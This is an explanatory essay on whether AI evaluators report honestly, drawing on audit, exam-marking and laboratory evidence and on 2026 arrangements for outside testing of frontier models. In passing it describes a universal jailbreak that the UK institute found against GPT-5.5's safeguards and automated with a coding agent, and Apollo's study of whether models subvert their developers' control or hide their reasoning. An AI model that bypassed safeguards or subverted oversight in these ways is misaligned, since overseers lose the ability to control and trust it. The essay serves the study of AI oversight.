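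If the evaluator publishes a fixed list of tasks, the developer trains for that list and has no reason to work on anything else. If the evaluator instead draws a task at random from a private collection, the developer has to prepare for every task it thinks might come up. Hiding the test can therefore make the developer use its own knowledge of which tasks matter, including some the evaluator has never thought of.

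The effect weakens as the developer sees more tasks. Let F be the number of possible tasks, k the number revealed in each round and t the number of rounds. Let B be the largest difference that the choice of model can make to the score on any one task. Under their assumptions, the evaluator's loss from the developer's narrower training is at most

4B × kt ÷ (kt + F).

The formula gives the developer's initial belief about the tasks as much weight as F observed tasks. This belief is assumed to match society's priorities. With 400 possible tasks, the loss after ten rounds is at most about 0.10B if one task is revealed per round, and at most 0.8B if ten are.

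This is an upper limit, not a forecast. The loss can never exceed B, since no model can do worse than another by more than B on any task. The formula therefore stops being informative once the developer has seen a third of all the tasks, about 133 in this example. At ten tasks per round, that takes 14 rounds.

Revealing fewer tasks slows the developer's learning but makes each score noisier, because the random error shrinks only as k grows. Truong and colleagues recommend that evaluators also keep correcting their collections, using incident reports and audits to find what they have missed. In simulations based on a standard multiple-choice benchmark, the loss kept growing without corrections, but with corrections it rose and then fell. The worst combination was revealing many tasks and updating rarely, which they note is how many benchmarks work by default.

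This is a reason to hide tasks from the developer, whereas Li and Xu's theorem gives a reason to hide the score from the evaluator. An honest evaluator could keep its tasks private and still give a regulator the full score. It could also publish the number of attempts, as Singh and colleagues recommend, without revealing any tasks.

Even with an honest evaluator, pass/fail results have one advantage in repeated testing. They give a developer at most one bit of information per attempt, while detailed scores on every task can show the developer exactly what to train for.

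## Evidence from audits, examinations and experiments

Most of the argument so far rests on models and invented numbers. Economists have also measured how much pollution auditors and schoolteachers misreported results when there was a pass mark and they were free to misreport. Their behaviour provides a check on several of the theorem's premises.

### Readings just under the limit

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studies factories in Gujarat, India. Since 1996, plants there with a high potential to pollute have had to hire a certified private auditor. The auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the plant's air and water, and sends the readings to the state regulator. The plant chooses the auditor and pays the fee.

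To check these readings, the researchers sent staff from engineering colleges to make unannounced visits soon afterwards and measure the same pollutants at the same places. The difference is clearest for airborne particles, which have a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre.

| Particle reading | Share of auditors' readings | Share of back-check readings |
|---|---|---|
| Above the limit | 7% | 59% |
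| 75–100% of the limit | 73% | 19% |
| Below 75% of the limit | 20% | 22% |

Across all pollutants, 56% of readings were within the limit, and auditors falsely reported another 29% as within it. If they never reported a compliant reading as over the limit, about two in three of their "compliant" readings were true.

The auditors had to file a number, but most meant little more than "pass". Duflo and colleagues suggest that a reading just under the limit attracts less attention than one far below it. Such a reading may also have been the easiest to report for a clean plant, since documenting a very low one takes proper sampling. The regulator considered the audits useless for enforcement and mostly reviewed them as a formality, much as the judge stops listening to a prosecutor who always announces "incriminating".

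Premise 1, that the evaluator runs the announced test, probably failed as well. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a full audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the sample, cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors can't have taken all the readings. A pass/fail test would not have helped, because an auditor who skips the measurements can make up a "pass" as easily as a number.

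Gujarat already had several of the safeguards that people propose for AI evaluators, but plants still chose their own auditors. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its licence for a false report.

### Changing who chooses and who pays

The main part of the study was a two-year experiment with 473 plants. At random, the researchers put about half of them under a new system with four changes:

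- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- The engineering colleges back-checked a random 20% of readings.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

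False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, from 29% of readings to about 5%. By the same rough calculation, about nine in ten "compliant" readings were now true. Auditors still shaded some readings, since 39% of their particle readings fell just under the limit, compared with 14% of the back-checks.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported 18 percentage points fewer compliant readings at plants under the new system, so better auditors don't explain the improvement. Conflicts of interest of this kind seem to respond to incentives, even when the people involved stay the same.

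Every plant in the new system got all four changes, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. A plant could still bribe an auditor it hadn't chosen if there were no back-checks, and auditors known for leniency would still win business if they weren't randomly assigned. They have some evidence on accuracy pay, which began a year after the other changes. Reported pollution at plants in the new system rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation just as accuracy pay began, although other things could have changed at the same time.

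Accuracy pay, which rewards agreement with an independent recheck, is worth considering for AI evaluators. It gives the evaluator a reason to be careful that a flat fee does not, and it weakens premise 3 by making a false report costly. But it requires a quantity that a second team can measure again, and it is harder for two teams to agree on a model's safety margin than to sample the same chimney a fortnight apart.

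The plants also responded to more accurate reports. About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. But the share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, an increase that could be due to chance. The reductions came mainly from the dirtiest plants, perhaps because the regulator was far more likely to penalize them severely. It threatened closure or cut off the plant's power in under 10% of cases where its own inspectors found pollution less than 1.5 times the limit, and in over 70% of cases where they found more than ten times the limit.

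Premise 6, that the second party can only accept or refuse, did not hold in Gujarat. The regulator had a range of penalties and used the harsher ones for worse violations, so it needed to know how far over the limit a plant was. It would have learned much less from an honest "fail" than from an honest number.

Reforms elsewhere have mostly been milder. The American Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 put auditors of public companies under a new oversight body and restricted the other services they could sell to their clients. In 2008, New York's attorney general got credit-rating agencies to agree to charge for ratings upfront. Neither reform stopped companies from choosing who audited or rated them, and in every auditing market that Duflo and colleagues knew of in 2013, the audited party hired the auditor directly.

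### Marks just over the line

Evaluators can also be biased for reasons other than money. In *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, Dee, Dobbie and colleagues (2019) studied New York's Regents Examinations, which students must pass to finish high school. The exams are scored from 0 to 100, and the important cut-offs were 55 and 65. Until 2012, teachers marked the exams of students at their own school.

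Dee and colleagues studied 1.6 million exams that about 515,000 New York City students took between 2004 and 2010. They fitted a smooth curve to the number of students at each score, ignoring scores near the cut-offs of 55 and 65. Fewer students than expected from the curve scored just below the cut-offs, and more scored at or just above them. The researchers estimate that teachers raised about 44% of the scores that would have fallen just short, or 6% of all exams.

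The teachers knew the exact score and could change it, like the evaluator in the running example who sees the exact margin and reports only "pass". The rules required teachers to mark every maths and science paper scoring between 60 and 64 a second time, which drew their attention to near misses.

However, the teachers were more reluctant to lie than premise 3 assumes. On the English exam, one extra mark for an essay usually added four points to the final score, so a student on 61 needed one extra mark to pass and a student on 60 needed two. Teachers were noticeably less willing to help the student on 60. They also changed fewer scores, though still some, on a chemistry exam made up entirely of multiple-choice questions, where raising a score meant altering an answer instead of judging an essay generously.

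The obvious explanations for the inflation don't hold up well:

- **Pressure on schools.** Teachers lifted about 60% of near misses in 2001–2002, before two accountability systems began to judge schools by these exams, and 42% in 2008–2010, when both were in force.
- **Bonuses.** In a randomised trial that linked staff pay partly to exam results, the rate was 41% in schools that could earn the bonus and 44% in those that couldn't.
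- **Getting students through high school.** Teachers also lifted 37% of near misses at the 65 mark on optional advanced exams.

Dee and colleagues conclude that teachers inflated scores mostly to spare students the consequences of narrowly failing, and that this had become normal within particular groups of teachers. A department's rate of score inflation in 2004–2006 predicted its rate in 2007–2009 if the same teachers were still there, but hardly at all if they had all left.

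These teachers had a positive bias b that didn't depend on pay, so a flat fee would not have removed it. An AI evaluator whose staff have spent months working alongside a developer's engineers may have a similar bias, even if its contract gives it no incentive to favor the developer.

### What stopped the teachers

Two newspapers exposed the pattern in February 2011. That May, the state banned schools from re-marking papers, whatever the score. In 2012, some schools joined a pilot in which teachers from other schools marked the papers at central sites, and by 2013 all the city's schools used central marking. The table gives the estimated share of scores just below 65 that teachers raised.

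| June exams | Rules in force | Pilot schools | Other schools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Own school marks and may re-mark | 73% | 62% |
| 2011 | Own school marks once | 17% | 13% |
| 2012 | Central marking in pilot schools only | 0.4% | 12% |
| 2013 | Central marking everywhere | About none | About none |

In this evidence, the ban on re-marking is perhaps closest to hiding the score from the evaluator. A teacher who marks each answer once, before anyone has added up the total, often won't know which papers are near misses. The ban removed about four fifths of the inflation without replacing the teachers or changing their sympathies. Bad publicity may have caused part of the drop, though, since teachers now knew that outsiders were looking at the scores.

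Central marking removed the rest by replacing the evaluators with markers who had no connection with the students, so there was less reason to hide anything from them. No school tried central marking without the ban, so it is unknown whether it would have been enough alone.

The false passes had mixed effects on the students who got them. Dee and colleagues estimate that a lifted score increased a student's chance of graduating by about 17 percentage points, but reduced the chance of meeting the requirements for an advanced diploma by about 10. After the reforms, the first-attempt pass rate among students scoring near the cut-off fell by 27 percentage points, but the share who passed within two years fell by only 11. So about three in five of the students who failed at first because of the reforms passed later, many of them after further study.

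Retests are valuable in this case because the student can improve between attempts. They do harm when a developer resubmits the same unsafe model until it passes by chance. A rule on retesting AI models could therefore depend on what the developer has changed since the last failure.

### Commitment in the laboratory

Researchers can't easily vary how firmly an evaluator is bound to report honestly in the field. Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, varied this in a laboratory, using a game much like the prosecutor's problem. According to their 2019 working paper, 384 undergraduates at New York University played 25 rounds each, and the analysis uses the last ten.

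An urn holds one red ball and two blue ones, and the computer draws one. The receiver earns $2 for guessing its colour correctly, while the sender earns $2 if the receiver guesses red, whatever the ball's colour. The sender first announces a plan, such as "always say red if the ball is red, and say red half the time if it is blue". She then sees the ball and can secretly change the plan. The computer uses the announced plan with probability 20%, 80% or 100%, depending on the session, and the changed one otherwise. Senders can lie in half the sessions, and in the rest they can only tell the truth or send a blank message.

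If a sender can lie, no plan can persuade the receiver with less than 50% commitment. Suppose she announces an honest plan but says "red" whenever she gets to change it. Of every six balls, two are red and four are blue. If the computer uses the changed plan half the time, she also says "red" for two of the blue balls. Half of the four "red" messages are then true, which is just enough for the receiver to be willing to guess red.

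The next table shows how much information the senders' messages carried, measured by the correlation between the ball's colour and the guess a perfectly rational receiver would make. A value of 0 means no useful information and 1 means full information.

| Chance that the announced plan applies | Can lie: predicted | Can lie: observed | Can't lie: predicted | Can't lie: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
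| 20% | 0 | 0.00 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

The results broadly follow the theory. More commitment made messages more informative when senders could lie, but less informative when they couldn't. In the second case, commitment let senders bind themselves to withholding information. Receivers also understood what commitment meant, paying close attention to the announced plan when it was certain to apply and largely ignoring it when it applied only one time in five.

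Senders who could lie after seeing the ball did so freely. In the sessions with 80% commitment, the plans they announced scored 0.43 for informativeness, while the plans they switched to scored 0.02. Premise 3 therefore looks realistic for strangers playing for small stakes. The theory's assumption that people use commitment skilfully looks weaker, because Fréchette and colleagues found a group of senders with what they call "commitment blindness", who behaved as if they had no commitment power even when they did.

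In theory, if senders are fully committed to a reporting plan, it shouldn't matter whether they can lie in their messages, because the receiver knows the plan and the plan always applies. In the experiment, however, informativeness was 0.77 when senders couldn't lie and 0.34 when they could. If evaluators behave like the students in the experiment, making results checkable will help more than binding evaluators to a reporting policy they design themselves.

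The experiment tests the theory around Li and Xu's theorem more than the theorem itself. The sender, like a captured evaluator, always wants the receiver to make the same guess, and she knows the receiver's standard.

### AI scores that outsiders can check

Epoch AI, a research organisation, compared developers' published scores with its own on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. It took one model from each of eight developers, all released between 2023 and 2025. OpenAI reported 85.7% for GPT-5, for instance, and Epoch measured 84.5%. The largest overstatement was for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, at 69.8% against 67%. None of the eight differences was statistically significant. (For one of them, Mistral Large, the developer had published no score, so Epoch used a third party's figure that the developer had endorsed.)

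Epoch's margins of error were wide enough that the test would have missed a single developer overstating its score by less than roughly four to six points. Six of the eight published scores were higher than Epoch's, but the average gap across all eight was 0.7 points, well within what chance would produce.

Developers therefore seem to report this graded score fairly honestly, which is some evidence against the idea that nobody can believe a score on a fine scale. But premise 3 doesn't hold here, because anyone with access to the model can run the same questions, and a developer that inflated its score by ten points would expect somebody to notice. GPQA also has no pass mark that decides whether a model is released. The comparison provides little evidence about a private test for dangerous abilities, where the developer would prefer a low score and outsiders may not be allowed to see the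 questions.

There is much less AI evidence on evaluators who depend on developers' money. Dave and colleagues simulated a market in which six invented developers compete for users and funding. In one version, the evaluator becomes a company that charges for submissions. Developers can pay for several private attempts, of which only the best counts, and those who pay get an early indication of how new tests will weigh different abilities.

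Only two runs of the version with the paid evaluator used language models to make the strategic decisions. In both, the gap between published scores and users' satisfaction was slightly wider than in a matching run without the evaluator, by 0.011 and 0.008 in the simulation's units. Market concentration fell in both runs but rose on average in 30 runs that used fixed rules instead of language models. That rise could have been chance, and two runs are too few to settle which result is right.

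Even the wider gap is nearly built into the model, because extra attempts raise the best score by luck alone. The simulated evaluator also never lies about a result, so the simulation covers hidden retests but not misreporting.

### Does a graded scale spread the inflation out?

In Gujarat and New York, much of the misreporting clustered at the pass/fail cutoff. A graded scale with no cutoff might avoid this. The best-known graded scale with a conflict of interest is the credit rating, which the company issuing the debt usually pays for.

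Duflo and colleagues cite two studies of credit ratings. Griffin and Tang (2011) compared two teams at one agency that both assessed CDOs, which are securities built from bundles of debt. The internal surveillance team was more accurate than the team that dealt with the business side, and the difference between their assessments predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

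These results suggest that a conflict of interest can distort ratings even on a graded scale with no single pass mark. If the client benefits from every step up, the evaluator has a reason to inflate ratings anywhere on the scale. Readers could correct for uniform inflation if they knew its size, but inflation that depends on how much business is at stake is harder to correct, because readers may not know that amount for each rating.

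The contrast between graded scores and pass marks is not sharp. The Regents scale had 101 points, and teachers inflated scores mainly where a point had consequences. Scores even bunched slightly at 75 and 85, which some colleges and schools used as requirements. A graded AI safety score would probably be inflated in the same way once regulators or customers based a decision on a particular value. The method of Dee and colleagues also can't detect evenly spread inflation, because giving every student two extra points would have shifted the curve without creating a break in it.

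The scores were still useful despite the tampering. Researchers could see the bunching in New York only because teachers had to record a score rather than a plain "pass". Anyone reading the scores could also treat a 65 with more suspicion than an 80. So if an evaluator will see the exact result anyway, there is a case for making it report a number, because people can sometimes detect dishonest reporting from the numbers.

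None of these studies compares the two test formats under the theorem's conditions. In both field studies, the evaluators could see the exact result, so the cut-off applied to the report rather than the test. The rating studies compare agencies or teams that all used graded scales. A laboratory experiment could make the comparison by giving senders a negative payoff for bad draws, hiding the receivers' standards from the senders, and showing half of the senders the exact draw and the other half only "pass" or "fail". With the running example's payoffs, the theory predicts that a "pass" would be more convincing from senders who see only "pass" or "fail".

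## How frontier AI evaluations are reported and used

Arrangements in late 2026 differ greatly from that experiment. Developers test their own frontier models, see the full results and decide whether to release the models. A few outside organisations now work inside the companies and publish their conclusions, but the companies can usually stop some of the evidence from being published.

To compare any of these arrangements with Li and Xu's model, it helps to know who chooses the test, who sees the result, who can alter the public report, who decides on release, and whether the output is pass/fail or graded.

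### METR at Anthropic

METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models and reviews what developers publish about risk. Its terms with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, changed a lot during 2026.

Under the older terms, Anthropic could veto a review or redact any part of it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under those terms, with only Anthropic's internal risk report as evidence. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR changed some wording after the company's comments but none of its conclusions. This is reassuring about that review but is weaker evidence about the arrangement, because outsiders could not have read a review that Anthropic had vetoed.

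Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. The Ukrainian journalist Сизов (2026) gives the terms in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk staff. Anthropic gave up its veto but can still require redactions in narrow categories that the two sides fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

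Anthropic does not publish everything because some of the information would help malicious actors and some, such as facts about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. It wants outsiders to see that material and then share evidence and conclusions.

The first big test of this idea came three weeks later with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from using AI in the research. For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a wider right than the October terms describe, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.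 METR could publish its main conclusions freely, and it added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could speed up other developers. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, then asked for the full text. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused on 4 December, writing that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and conceding that withholding the evidence "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" (White, 2026). Byrne replied the same day. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing trade secrets, but argued that this did not justify withholding them from a parliamentary committee, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December (Byrne, 2026; both sources are titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development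 at Anthropic*).

A right to redact is much weaker than the freedom to misreport in Li and Xu's model. Anthropic could remove evidence but couldn't replace METR's conclusion, and METR told readers that evidence was missing. Still, removing evidence makes a conclusion less persuasive, which helps a developer that dislikes the conclusion and hurts one that likes it. Redacting unwelcome findings more heavily than welcome ones would therefore be a bad sign, but a single assessment can't reveal such a pattern. Anthropic's stated reason for redacting would apply whatever the finding had been, so it is plausible but would also be convenient cover for a company with something to hide.

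### OpenAI's embedded assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the terms. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) to date, setting its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Transluce is another of the four.

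Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models scheme against their developers, has the best-documented agreement. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will assess four claims:

- Training did not reward models for subverting their developers' control.
- Strong tests do not bring out such subversion.
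- Models have not attempted it during use inside the company.
- The reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee tells it only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report that.

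Under this rule, readers learn when OpenAI has declined to attest to a point, which matters for the unravelling argument described earlier because they can draw a conclusion from the refusal. That conclusion is weaker the more often OpenAI would decline for innocent reasons, and company lawyers can usually find such a reason.

Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-like access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. OpenAI says the agreements meet its commitments under the White House Accord, in which companies pledged to work with outside evaluators.

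### The UK institute and the tests it didn't get to run

The UK's AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with developers. In 2026 it tested the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes the test. OpenAI supplied a set of malicious hacking requests. The institute's experts found a universal jailbreak, a single pattern of attack that got forbidden answers across the whole set. They used OpenAI's coding agent to build software that kept reapplying the pattern as a conversation went on.

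This was a clear failure that anyone with the pattern could reproduce. But the institute did not verify the final version of the safeguards, so the outside evidence does not cover the version that mattered for release. A pass/fail gate would have required another test at that point. Without one, a reader who sees a fail followed by the developer's assurance of a repair has little more than the developer's word that the safeguards work.

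The institute's access to models depends on the developer. In September, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the institute. Two weeks later, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) carried reports that the institute would not get new models from either company. On 3 December, a minister said in a parliamentary answer that the institute "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment" (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026). These accounts can all be true if the institute tests some models but not others.

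Li and Xu's evaluator must run the test it announced. A developer that can skip an outside test hasn't made that commitment. Outsiders should interpret a missing test differently depending on whether they know it's missing. In these cases they knew because journalists found out.

### Doubts about independence

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take back. METR has disclosed that some of its people have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with comparable ties, such as having lived with or dated the people under audit, would normally have to step aside.

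METR accepts no payment for its assessments, so money is less of an issue than it is for some other evaluators. METR may depend more on access to models, which companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it along with free use. Of 15 model evaluation reports that METR lists, 12 were partnerships with the developer. The other three covered Chinese models from the DeepSeek and Qwen families.

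In the running example, a strict second party stops relying on the evaluator's report once the evaluator's bias is just over 0.2. Nobody has measured on that scale how much an evaluator minds losing its access or its friends. The New York teachers who, out of sympathy, raised scores just below the pass mark suggest that such a bias can be large even when no money changes hands.

METR's published record is some evidence that it reports honestly. In May 2026, it reviewed Anthropic's February report arguing that its models posed little risk of runaway automated research, and found that the report did not adequately support that conclusion (METR, 2026). METR objected in particular to a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions. A fully captured evaluator would not have published that criticism. But no Anthropic release depended on this criticism or METR's later ones, so they don't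 show what METR would do if its verdict could stop a release.

Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to embed evaluators, though Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that the company itself considers pooled or government funding better.

More than 100 researchers and practitioners signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want evaluators to keep full editorial control, to have no other significant business with the company they evaluate, and to take no payment that depends on the findings. METR's terms at Anthropic and Apollo's at OpenAI only partly meet the first condition, because both companies can have evidence removed. The signatories also want companies to embed several evaluators and let them say where they disagree. This is a good idea because, as the running example showed, two evaluators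 with different known standards can together convey a grade that neither could convey alone.

### Gates inside the companies

In all these cases, the developer still decides whether to release the model. Developers usually structure that decision around *capability thresholds*, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a company promises to take further action.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) has two of these levels. A model that reaches "High" in an area such as biology or hacking needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development as well. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) uses a list of "Critical Capability Levels" in a similar way. Crossing a threshold in either framework usually changes which safeguards the company must have in place, rather than simply determining whether it can release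 the model. The decision therefore has more than two options, so a third grade can be believable for the reasons given earlier.

The people who judge whether a model has crossed a threshold have usually seen all the evidence. Anthropic's handling of research automation in 2026 illustrates the consequences.

One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI speeding up AI research by a factor of two. The public version of the company's August risk report acknowledged a large speed-up, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied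 a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also found that these models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

This is a near miss in the sense of the running example. Anthropic chose the measure, saw the number and wrote a public sentence with only two possible versions, "not yet" or "yes". The sentence matched the central estimate, so nobody need have lied. But a reader of the public report could not tell whether the number was 1.97 or 1.2, and a reader who suspected that Anthropic preferred "not yet" had little reason to think the margin was wide. The difference became public because an outsider with access to the private report was free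 to write about it.

On 10 November, Anthropic declared in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on what it expected from future models and the overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The verdict had therefore changed in three months, for a reason that checking the same indicator again would not have revealed.

Companies sometimes hold back their own models. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The UK MP David Reed referred in a parliamentary question to a decision by Anthropic to pause the release of its next frontier model.

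A decision like OpenAI's is evidence against complete capture, since a developer that gained from every release would never cancel one. It is weaker evidence against a moderate bias, because a moderately biased developer would still cancel some releases. In the running example, a developer with a bias of 0.3 drops any model it knows has a margin below −0.3, and even one with a bias of 0.8 drops the worst tenth.

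### Grades that don't gate anything

Several organisations publish grades with more than two levels. MLCommons, an industry consortium that writes benchmarks, uses its AILuminate benchmark to grade chatbots' responses to hazardous requests on a five-level scale from Poor to Excellent. The middle grades depend on how a system's rate of unsafe answers compares with that of reference models, so "Good" means roughly as safe as those models. In the AI Safety Index, published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, a panel of experts gives companies letter grades for their practices rather than for individual models.

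Developers can release a model whatever grade it gets from the Future of Life Institute or AILuminate. The Institute doesn't profit from releases, and a developer that dislikes its grade can ignore it. Graded reports are easiest to believe under these conditions. If customers began to require a "Very Good" from AILuminate before buying, developers would care most about the cutoff for that grade, and the consortium behind AILuminate, whose members include AI companies, would come under pressure over results near the cutoff.

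AVERI, the audit organisation that took part in Google's double-blind test, uses four AI Assurance Levels to grade how much confidence an audit can support. The lowest level corresponds to an audit of limited length, and the highest to continuous checking that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. An auditor could reach the highest level and conclude with great confidence that a model is dangerous, though people could easily mistake the scale for a safety rating.

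In the damp survey, the bank would learn from an assurance level whether the surveyor took twenty readings or two and whether the house's owner could have tampered with the meter, but not how wet the walls are. Li and Xu's problem is also milder for assurance levels. An auditor's access, time and methods leave traces that the company and other auditors can check, so they are harder to exaggerate than a private finding.

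### Whether the law lets a finding block a release

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries, but it does not give evaluators a veto over releases or require an agency to approve them.

A 2025 version of another Californian bill, SB 813, came closer to a pass/fail certificate. The state's attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI developers, and certification would have given a developer a defence in some lawsuits over harm. Developers could still have released models without certification. Because the result would have been binary and valuable, and developers would have chosen their certifiers, this is the setting where shopping for a lenient certifier does the most damage.

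Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, commit to defining an acceptable level of risk in advance and holding back any model that exceeds that level. They also agree to use independent evaluators, with some exceptions, and to send a report on the model to the EU's AI Office. An evaluator's bad finding doesn't block a release by itself. But under the AI Act, the law behind the code, the European Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, so the regulator can act on the finding and has more than two possible responses.

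In October 2026 The Next Web described a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in the US Congress. Under the bill, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

This would reverse the order of play in Li and Xu's model, where nothing happens until the second party agrees. If release goes ahead unless the government can prove a catastrophe is imminent, an unbiased developer in the running example releases every model with a margin above zero, which is 50 of every 100 models, with an average margin of 0.5. The second party's gain, averaged over the lenient and strict types, falls from 0.04 under the best binary test to −0.05. The developer no longer needs to persuade anyone, so it makes little difference whether its report is pass/fail or graded.

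### Who plays which part

| Case | Who chooses the test | Who sees the result | Who can alter the public report | Who decides on release | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, November 2026 | METR, using Anthropic's data | METR and Anthropic | Anthropic, by redaction that METR discloses | Anthropic | Graded estimate |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Both, by agreeing four claims | Apollo and OpenAI | OpenAI, by redaction that Apollo can describe | OpenAI | A finding on each claim |
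| UK institute on GPT-5.5's safeguards | The institute, with OpenAI's list of requests | The institute and OpenAI | Each writes its own account | OpenAI | Jailbreak found |
| Anthropic's threshold for research speed, August 2026 | Anthropic | Anthropic, then METR | Anthropic | Anthropic | Binary report of a graded estimate |
| OpenAI on GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI | Not released |
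| AILuminate | MLCommons | MLCommons | MLCommons | The developer | Five grades |
| AI Safety Index | Future of Life Institute | Its expert panel | Future of Life Institute | No release at stake | Letter grades |

Developers that test their own models are the closest match to the theorem's evaluator. When OpenAI or Anthropic assesses its own model, it designs the test, sees the result in private, writes the report, gains from a good release, loses from a disastrous one, and can drop the project without anyone else's approval. METR and Apollo cannot drop the project themselves. They publish findings, and others decide whether to act on them.

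Even developers fit the theorem's assumptions only partly. They can change their tests from one model to the next, so their commitment to an announced test (premise 1) is weak. They also keep the full results, so their pass/fail statements are binary reports rather than binary tests. The second party is often unclear, though it might be a company's board, a large customer, or the European Commission. The theorem does not apply where nobody else has to agree.

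Embedded evaluators make misreporting riskier for a developer, which moves the developer some way from limited commitment towards full commitment. In the running example, an expected penalty of 0.2 for each false "top" is enough to make three grades believable. If an embedded evaluator exposes half of all false reports, the penalty for each exposure has to be 0.4. If the developer can then redact so much that only half of those exposures convince anyone, the penalty for each convincing exposure has to rise to 0.8. Redaction rights therefore don't have to be abused very often to undo a good part of the benefit of embedded access.

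The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, holds that outside assessments can complement a company's internal processes but not replace them, because internal teams know their systems best. This accurately describes practice in late 2026. Whether it should stay that way depends on how much one trusts the companies, which know the most about their systems but also have the most to gain.

Tests at release, whether pass/fail or graded, also come too late to prevent harm during development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model shortly before release could not have caught incidents like the 2026 breach at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model could do harm inside the company long before anyone decides whether to release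 it.

### The case for a pass/fail gate

Supporters of a plain verdict rarely mention misreporting. They want outside findings to have consequences, and they want a way around trade secrets.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions. It proposes that developers make definite safety claims for evaluators to verify or falsify, as auditors do in other high-stakes industries. A developer can dispute the meaning of a numerical score for months, but it is much harder to proceed unchanged after an evaluator has publicly falsified the claim on which a release depended.

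Apollo Research argues that an independent party can examine sensitive material and report only the conclusion, which gives developers credibility without revealing the material. Weapons inspectors accept a pass/fail result, shown as a green or red light, for much the same reason.

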